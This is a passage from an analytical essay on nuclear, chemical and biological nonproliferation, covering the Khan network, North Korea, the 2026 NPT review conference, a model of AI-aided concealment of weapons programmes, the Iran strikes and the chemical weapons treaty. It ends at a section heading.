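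Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues that the United States made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to withdraw the protection of American forces, on which it depended. The paper is a detailed history of one country, so it can show how such pressure works but not how often it succeeds.

Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries with more agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig found a similar pattern for sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or bomb design. Both results may partly reflect the recipients' intentions, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek foreign technology. Alexander Montgomery has argued that foreign help can sometimes hinder a weapons programme.

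Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed. He accepts that power programmes provide trained staff, plutonium and a cover story, but argues that they also attract foreign spies and inspectors and give a country more to lose from sanctions, as South Korea found when its power station was at stake.

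These findings can be reconciled, because countries can have power reactors without the enrichment or reprocessing plants that make bomb material. Miller could also have missed a moderate effect of nuclear power, because so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons.

The treaty's effect is hard to estimate because countries chose whether to join. Most members have kept their promise, but many never wanted a bomb and gave up little by joining. Countries determined to have one, such as India and Pakistan, could stay out. Comparing members with non-members would therefore exaggerate the treaty's effect. But some members did want weapons, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and then broke the rules. Membership at least forced them to hide the work and gave other countries a legal basis for objecting.

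Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear-industry power, and to domestic agreement on using that power. This seems a better explanation than the treaty alone, although it applies less well to the Soviet Union's allies, which the Soviets restrained.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, and then helped build its enrichment programme with parts from European firms. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

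The A. Q. Khan network got around export controls by splitting up the work. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, dealers in Dubai shipped them, and workshops in several countries supplied other components. Individual parts could look harmless, and some of the countries had weak export laws or none that applied. Libya also received a bomb design, although it had made little progress with its centrifuges.

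In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. The Pakistani government pardoned him and denied any involvement, but many analysts doubt that denial. In 2004 the Security Council required all countries to adopt export controls and to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other private groups.

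Each new holder of a weapon is also a possible supplier, and the earlier calculation about holders did not include this danger. If one holder sells, the number of holders can grow even if none of the original exporters change their policies. Libya's difficulties show that such sales have limits, because a buyer still needs engineers who can make the equipment work.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium, and only once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When they asked to visit two sites that might hold waste from this work, the government refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

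North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It froze its small reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The Yongbyon reactor could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year, so the eight-year freeze probably prevented about eight bombs. The freeze also stopped work on two larger reactors that could have made plutonium for many more.

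North Korea complained that the power reactors were years behind schedule, and it secretly bought enrichment technology from Khan. In 2002 American officials confronted it over the enrichment, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Safeguards had given more than ten years' warning before that test, but other governments could not agree on a response. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. China didn't want its neighbour to collapse, and North Korea's economy was so isolated that American sanctions had little to cut off. Miller expects sanctions to fail against this kind of government, although another ISSF review notes that most theories of international relations could not account for North Korea's success.

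The 1994 agreement rewarded cheating, as its critics say, but the main alternatives were war or an unrestrained plutonium programme. The freeze delayed the arsenal considerably, and would probably have done more good if both governments had kept their promises on time.

### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

Kenneth Waltz thought the danger of proliferation was overrated, and argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow spread might make the world more stable. Wars often start because leaders expect to win with acceptable losses. Nuclear weapons make the possible losses obvious, and a country needs only a few that could survive an attack to deter a much stronger enemy. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as the old ones. He preferred gradual to rapid spread because it would give each new nuclear state and its neighbours time to adjust.

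Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations handling the weapons have their own routines and interests. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it has a bomb, and may neglect expensive measures that would help their own weapons survive an attack. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an American base mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The wrong alarm rang at another base, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft before an officer stopped them.

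Waltz could answer that no bomb went off, and that such scares taught the superpowers to be careful. The conflict between India and Pakistan offers evidence for both men. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held Kashmir and the two countries fought for more than two months. The weapons did not prevent the war, but may have helped keep it small.

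Waltz's argument requires each nuclear state to become much less dangerous as weapons spread. If each of nine holders has a 1 percent yearly chance of using a weapon, as in the earlier example, each of 25 holders would need a chance below 0.4 percent to keep the total risk from rising. Deterrence might reduce the risk of deliberate attack that much, but it does not reduce the risk of accidents or theft, and new nuclear states often have less money for safety equipment. Sagan's argument about spread is therefore stronger, even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious.

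### Unequal obligations

The most common complaint about the treaty is that it lets five countries keep weapons that everyone else must give up. In *Technology and Security in the 21st Century*, Mallik (2004) argues from an Indian perspective that technology controls can hide double standards, because the nuclear states keep developing their own arsenals while denying technology to poorer countries. In 2017 many countries without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty banning them, but no nuclear state has joined it.

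The nuclear states answer that the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament and that further cuts depend on the security situation. The United States and Russia can also point out that the world total of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80 percent since 1986. This reduction is substantial, but it is a weaker answer now that New START has expired and China is expanding its arsenal. The International Court of Justice also advised in 1996 that the nuclear states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, as well as take part in them.

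There is little evidence that slow disarmament has by itself led a country to build a bomb. The countries that built one mostly had dangerous neighbours or wanted status. Resentment over the slow pace has a clearer effect on cooperation. Brazil, for example, has refused the Additional Protocol and says the nuclear states should first make progress on disarmament.

### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like the two before it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward because he could see there was no consensus.

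The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupied, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.

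In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that these conferences cannot ignore regional disputes but should not focus on them. But states also disagreed about the review process itself. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked an agreement on improving it. Russia also wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons. Wan, too, thinks that the dispute over Iran hid the draft's other shortcomings.

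The conference's failure does not change anyone's legal obligations, because members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Conferences had also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005. But Do Hung Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong while inspections continue and nobody else has left. The greater risk is probably that members will gradually become less willing to accept new inspections or to act together against a violator. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

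### American allies

Doubts about American protection have revived talk among US allies of building their own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might do so if the threat from North Korea grew, and in several polls about 70 percent of South Koreans have supported the idea. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland should pursue options involving nuclear weapons. Neither country is known to have started a weapons programme.

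France has offered a partial alternative. Less than two months before the review conference, the French president announced a "forward deterrence" plan to extend nuclear cooperation to eight European partners, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). They report that the conference's fourth draft dropped an already weak passage on such arrangements. A French guarantee could give Poland or Germany less reason to build a bomb. But many countries outside Europe see it as more reliance on weapons that the treaty is supposed to help eliminate.

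The main difficulty for the United States is that its guarantees and threats depend on each other. In 1975 it could threaten South Korea with the loss of protection because Park's government still valued that protection. An ally that expects the Americans to leave anyway has much less to lose. Trade sanctions would still hurt, especially in South Korea, which imports its reactor fuel. But the United States would have to impose them on a country it also wants as a military partner.

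Sanctions also work only if a government believes that stopping its nuclear weapons program will bring relief. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. The American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 made promises of sanctions relief less credible.

### AI and hidden weapons programmes

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could help countries hide a weapons programme more than it helps others find one. AI might replace some of the experts a programme needs, and together with 3D printing it could reduce the need for foreign parts and large factories. It can also help detect programmes by searching satellite images and trade records for suspicious patterns. But companies improve general-purpose AI continuously, while the governments and agencies that run inspections tend to upgrade their tools only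 after a crisis.

They explore this with a mathematical model. Detection starts at 50 points and concealment at 20, because they think detection has the advantage today. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection rises by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, or by 12, 10 and 10 points in a more ambitious programme starting in the first year. The chance of detecting a secret attempt is

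0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(*κ* × gap))

where the gap is concealment minus detection. The constant *κ* is 0.4 normally and 0.6 under the ambitious programme. At *κ* = 0.4, detection is almost certain when concealment is 30 points behind, but has only a 12 percent chance when concealment is 10 points ahead.

Because this change is so abrupt, the results depend almost entirely on how long concealment stays ahead of detection. At the model's assumed average of one secret attempt every 20 years, each year of that lead adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. The years in the table are calculated from the model's equations.

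| Early doubling time of concealment | Detection upgrades | Years in the lead, out of 10 | Expected undetected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Ordinary | 3.7 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 3 years | Ambitious | 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 25 months | Ordinary | 5.6 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 25 months | Ambitious | 2.8 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 7 months | Ordinary | 8.9 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 7 months | Ambitious | 8.6 | 0.39 | 32% |

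In another version, the rate of attempts can rise fourfold as more countries come to think they can avoid detection. With the fastest growth and ordinary upgrades, the chance of at least one undetected attempt then reaches 76 percent.

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not a forecast. It is not evidence that AI favours concealment, because they assume it does. Concealment can reach 120 points, while detection never exceeds 82, even with the ambitious programme. The encouraging result in the second row also depends on ending the calculation after ten years. Under the same equations, concealment overtakes detection about four months later unless detection improves again.

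The paper's formula also contradicts its claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest-growth scenarios. Under the formula, the risk falls by only about 6 percent, because the maximum chance of escaping detection falls from 90 to 85 percent.

Even with better advice, a country still has to obtain uranium, build an enrichment plant or reactor, and run it long enough to make several kilograms of bomb material. Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic view from Montgomery, who expects governments to struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI spreads faster than earlier technologies and that many countries already have people who can use it. Allison and Herzog's best-supported advice may be to reduce the number of governments that want a bomb. In the basic model, halving the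 number of attempts halves the expected number that go undetected, however fast AI improves.

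## Iran: agreement, sabotage and bombing

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. To keep it from getting a bomb, other governments have used sanctions, export controls, a computer attack, assassinations, a negotiated agreement and two bombing campaigns. Analysts call sabotage and military action against a weapons programme counterproliferation. Like the milder measures, it mostly delays a programme, so we can use Iran's case to compare how much delay each measure caused and what harm it did.

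Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Newsday. In March 2025 US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran's leaders had not restarted that programme. Much of the dispute has therefore been about how quickly Iran could make a bomb if its leaders chose to.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon once it decided to. For a country that enriches uranium, it is roughly

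breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work its centrifuges can do per month

A uranium bomb needs a high proportion of uranium-235, which makes up only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium. Enrichment removes the other atoms, nearly all of them uranium-238. Most of them are gone long before the uranium reaches weapons grade, which is about 90 percent uranium-235. The last column below is based on a hypothetical country whose plants would need 12 months to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade.

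| Starting material | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Share of the work already done | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 140 | None | 12 months |
| 5 percent | 19 | About two-thirds | 4 months |
| 20 percent | 4 | About nine-tenths | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 0.7 | About 99 percent | Less than a week |

The table assumes that the country has enough starting material and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant and to turn the uranium into a working weapon, which might take from several months to two years. Breakout time is still useful because inspectors can monitor enrichment more easily than weapon design, but the calculation works only for plants that outsiders know about.

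### Stuxnet

In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had attacked the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. It searched for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, changed the machines' speed until they broke, and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

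The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka, who analysed the IAEA's inspection data in 2013, thought any delay was slight, because Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during the same period. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

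Output might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so the increase does not prove that the attack failed. But a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with the inspection data, because Iran had spare centrifuges and soon replaced the broken ones. Stuxnet killed nobody, and the inspectors stayed in place, so outsiders could see how quickly the plant recovered.

### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions:

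- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, in gas form, for 15 years.
- It would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years, and enrich with only 5,060 of them.
- It would not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain, for 15 years.
- It would redesign a reactor at Arak so that it produced little plutonium.
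- Inspectors would monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium mills for 25, and Iran would apply the Additional Protocol.

The Obama administration estimated that these limits raised breakout time from two or three months to about a year, because Iran had fewer centrifuges and more enrichment left to do. Monitoring the centrifuge workshops and uranium mills also made a secret plant harder to build, because Iran would have needed another source of centrifuges and uranium.

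The agreement's main weakness was that its most important limits were temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after 13 to 15 years, once those limits began to expire. Critics also objected that Iran kept its plants and its experts. But a government that wanted longer limits could have tried to negotiate them while the existing ones held.

### The American withdrawal and 60 percent

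President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages.

Iran's largest steps toward higher enrichment followed two acts of sabotage. In November 2020 attackers reportedly used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who Western governments believed had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks, and within a week of the second it was enriching to 60 percent. Iran may have wanted to take these steps anyway to gain leverage in talks with the United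 States, but the sabotage gave it an occasion to do so. The higher enrichment shortened breakout time by much more than the damage to the centrifuges had lengthened it.

Inspectors also saw less after Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and, in June 2022, removed the cameras that monitored compliance with the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) wrote that it could never recover its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that Iran's enrichment was still under safeguards until shortly before the 2025 strikes. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

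### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June.

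According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

These estimates concerned plants more than material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. Its threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The estimated stockpile contains about 265 kilograms, so it could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

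The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month, at the request of Britain, France and Germany, the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted came back into force. Iran's president said the country would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. But in November Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement after the IAEA's board passed another resolution against it.

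Some inspections resumed. By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged declared facilities at least once, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran gave inspectors no access to the bombed sites, where most of the sensitive material had been.

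### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November.

The attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant that made heavy water for reactors. They also came close to causing a reactor disaster. The IAEA found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. In May, a drone strike on the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates forced it to rely on backup diesel generators, according to an IAEA statement (2026).

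Intense fighting wound down in April, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, then expected inspections to go ahead. By November, inspectors had still visited only Bushehr.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral concerned the older case of unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions within the year. China and Russia voted against this resolution, and either could veto new measures in the council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise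 in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### What inspectors know

On 13 November Grossi reported that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Grossi's report does not mean that inspectors found evidence of diversion.

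The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium is at one site. In March Grossi said a significant quantity was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reported. Before the war, satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance. The agency cannot confirm whether the uranium is still there, how many centrifuges Iran has, or whether it is enriching anywhere. It also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the first strikes. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

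If that plant works, or another hidden plant like it exists, it could be a small fraction of the size of Natanz. Enriching uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade takes about one-thirtieth as much work as starting from 5 percent, as the table above shows.

The arguments continued to the end of November. The Institute for Science and International Security reported fast construction at a previously unknown tunnel site near Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. It thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. The Russian news agency Interfax reported Trump as saying that any new attack would "certainly" hit Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that inspectors have not entered. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites. He also said that Iran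 had built underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Osirak and other attacks

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Many people have cited the raid as proof that force can stop a nuclear programme, since Iraq never got a bomb.

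Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made misuse difficult. Before the raid, Iraq's leaders had kept the option of building a bomb without committing to it. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein backed a much larger secret enrichment programme, which inspectors found and ended after the 1991 Gulf War. By then Iraq may have been only a few years from a weapon.

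The raid may have deprived Iraq of a possible source of plutonium and forced it to start again with a harder technology. That does not mean the raid caused a net delay, because the new programme had much more money and political support than the old one. The raid long looked like a success because most of the new programme stayed hidden for a decade.

A second Israeli raid supports the case for force. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Syria depended on foreign expertise and was soon fighting a civil war, so the raid might have had a different result in a more capable or stable country.

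In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann found that some attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War had delayed the target's programme, by destroying plants or making foreign suppliers more cautious, but they doubted that an attack on Iran would work as well. Their sample was small, and past success rates probably overstate what force could achieve against a dispersed or buried programme, because attackers tend to choose targets they expect to destroy. Israel hit the reactors in Iraq and Syria before either had started operating, whereas by 2025 Iran could make its own centrifuges and had already enriched most of the material it would need.

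### Whether the bombing helped

The measures against Iran differed in how much they let inspectors see afterwards, as well as in how much time they bought.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Inspectors' view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Delay of between almost nothing and two years | About the same |
| 2015 agreement | Breakout time of about a year, for roughly three and a half years | Much better |
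| Sabotage in 2020 and 2021 | Damaged machines, followed by enrichment to 60 percent | Worse |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Delay of between a few months and two years | Nothing at the bombed sites |
| War of 2026 | No reliable estimate | Only Bushehr, as of November |

The case for the bombing starts with Iran's breakout time, which was less than a week in June 2025. Inspectors might have detected a dash for a bomb too late for anyone to stop it. The strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them. Iran's leaders also now know that Israel and the United States are willing to attack repeatedly, which may deter them from starting again. On this view, the lost inspections had limited value, because Iran had been restricting them since 2021 and had failed for years to explain what it did at undeclared sites.

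Opponents answer that the attacks destroyed what Iran could replace and caused inspectors to lose track of its 60 percent enriched uranium, which was hardest to make. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily and knew where that uranium was. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted that without inspectors, negotiators have to rely on their own governments' intelligence and have no agreed facts to start from. The attacks also gave Iran more reason to want a deterrent and to distrust talks, since the second attack came two days after a negotiating session.

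The attacks have probably also made future inspections harder to agree on. Iran now openly says it fears that inspections help an enemy plan an attack, a fear Coe and Vaynman describe, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Iran also said that an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Russia and China have joined Iran in asking for credible guarantees against further attacks before inspections resume.

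Both sides could be right over different periods. Suppose that without an attack Iran had a 5 percent chance each year of building a bomb, and that an attack would make this impossible for two years but raise the yearly chance to 15 percent afterwards because its leaders would want a bomb more. After two years, the chance that Iran has a bomb is about 10 percent without the attack and zero with it. After five years, it is 23 percent without the attack and 39 percent with it. The attack reduces the chance that Iran has a bomb until just before the end of the third year, and increases it after that. If the attack delays Iran by five years instead of two, the change comes after a little over seven years.

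These figures are invented, but they show why an early verdict will tend to favour force. The disagreement depends on how much the attack changes the yearly chance once Iran can rebuild. If Iran's leaders fear another attack more than they want a bomb, the chance may fall and the attack may look good over any period. An attacker can also strike again before the delay ends, but only if it can find the new plant. Without inspectors, it has to rely on spies and satellites, which missed most of Iraq's programme in the 1980s.

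The most useful evidence would be the uranium itself. The case for the strikes would be much stronger if inspectors found nearly all of the 440.9 kilograms buried at Isfahan in its original containers, and much weaker if some was missing or if dust samples from an undeclared site showed enrichment after June 2025. Neither finding would show whether Iran's leaders had been about to build a bomb, or whether the bombing changed their minds. Historians would need records of the leaders' decisions before and after the attacks, as Braut-Hegghammer had for Iraq, and those may not become available for decades. The lack of an Iranian bomb test since June 2025 is only weak evidence that the strikes worked, because Iran had not tested a bomb before them either.

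## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

The two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons apply equally to every member, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Both extend the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using these weapons in war but not making or keeping them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) followed in 1993 and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

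| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Declarations | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian chemical plants | A yearly report that many members skip |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None |
| If one member suspects another | It can demand an inspection of any site | It can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | A handful |

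### How chemical inspections work

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts, whether or not the treaty lists it. The treaty therefore allows chlorine for water treatment but bans its use in bombs, and it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the treaty sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules:

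- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some civilian uses. One raw material for mustard gas also goes into ballpoint-pen ink.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now an ingredient of plastics.

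Members also declare a fourth group of factories, which make other chemicals but could switch to weapons, according to India's treaty office, NACWC.

In a routine inspection, the OPCW checks a site against the government's declaration. Inspectors carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society's *CW Inspections*. By then they had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, leaving roughly three in five unvisited after 17 years. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015.

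Routine inspections cannot find a plant that a government has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore also allows challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, so no single great power has a veto. The host may cover sensitive equipment and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. These limits are a practical compromise between inspection and secrecy, but they also give a cheating government places to hide things.

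No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. If an inspection finds nothing, the government that requested it has helped clear its rival and may have revealed what its spies know. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its partners should have used the procedure in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of bombing three sites, one of which it describes as a questionable target. An inspection might have settled what was at that site, but the Syrian government could have delayed or obstructed it, and the United States and its partners wanted to punish the attack as well as investigate it.

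### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (2023). When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it had ten years to destroy its stockpile, but it took 26. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that a plant in Kentucky had destroyed the last declared munition. Fourteen countries declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons. According to NACWC, they destroyed 74 of these under supervision and converted the rest.

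The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty under which inspectors have verified the destruction of all declared stocks of a weapon that armies held in bulk. But inspectors can verify only the destruction of what a government shows them, and four countries, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, have never joined.

### Syria's hidden weapons

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400, the figure Asharq Al-Awsat gives. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. An international operation then removed and destroyed the chemicals.

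Chemical attacks continued. In 2020 the OPCW's staff formally blamed Syrian forces for several attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It was the first time the staff had formally held a member responsible for chemical attacks. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such suspension. The penalty was small for a government that had gassed its own people, but Russia could veto anything stronger in the Security Council.

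Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. About a year later, a UN official told the Security Council that over 100 sites beyond those Assad had declared may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*, though Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The government has since declared a hidden production plant and two storage sites, and inspectors watched 42 bombs being destroyed in August, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In November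 they found more equipment, probably for making or using chemical weapons.

Inspectors had said since 2014 that they could not confirm Assad's declaration. As in North Korea, they detected the problem years before anyone could act on it, and the sites opened only after a change of government. The inspections were still useful. After 2013, Assad's forces relied mainly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin, probably partly because they had lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

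### Poisonings and unpaid bills

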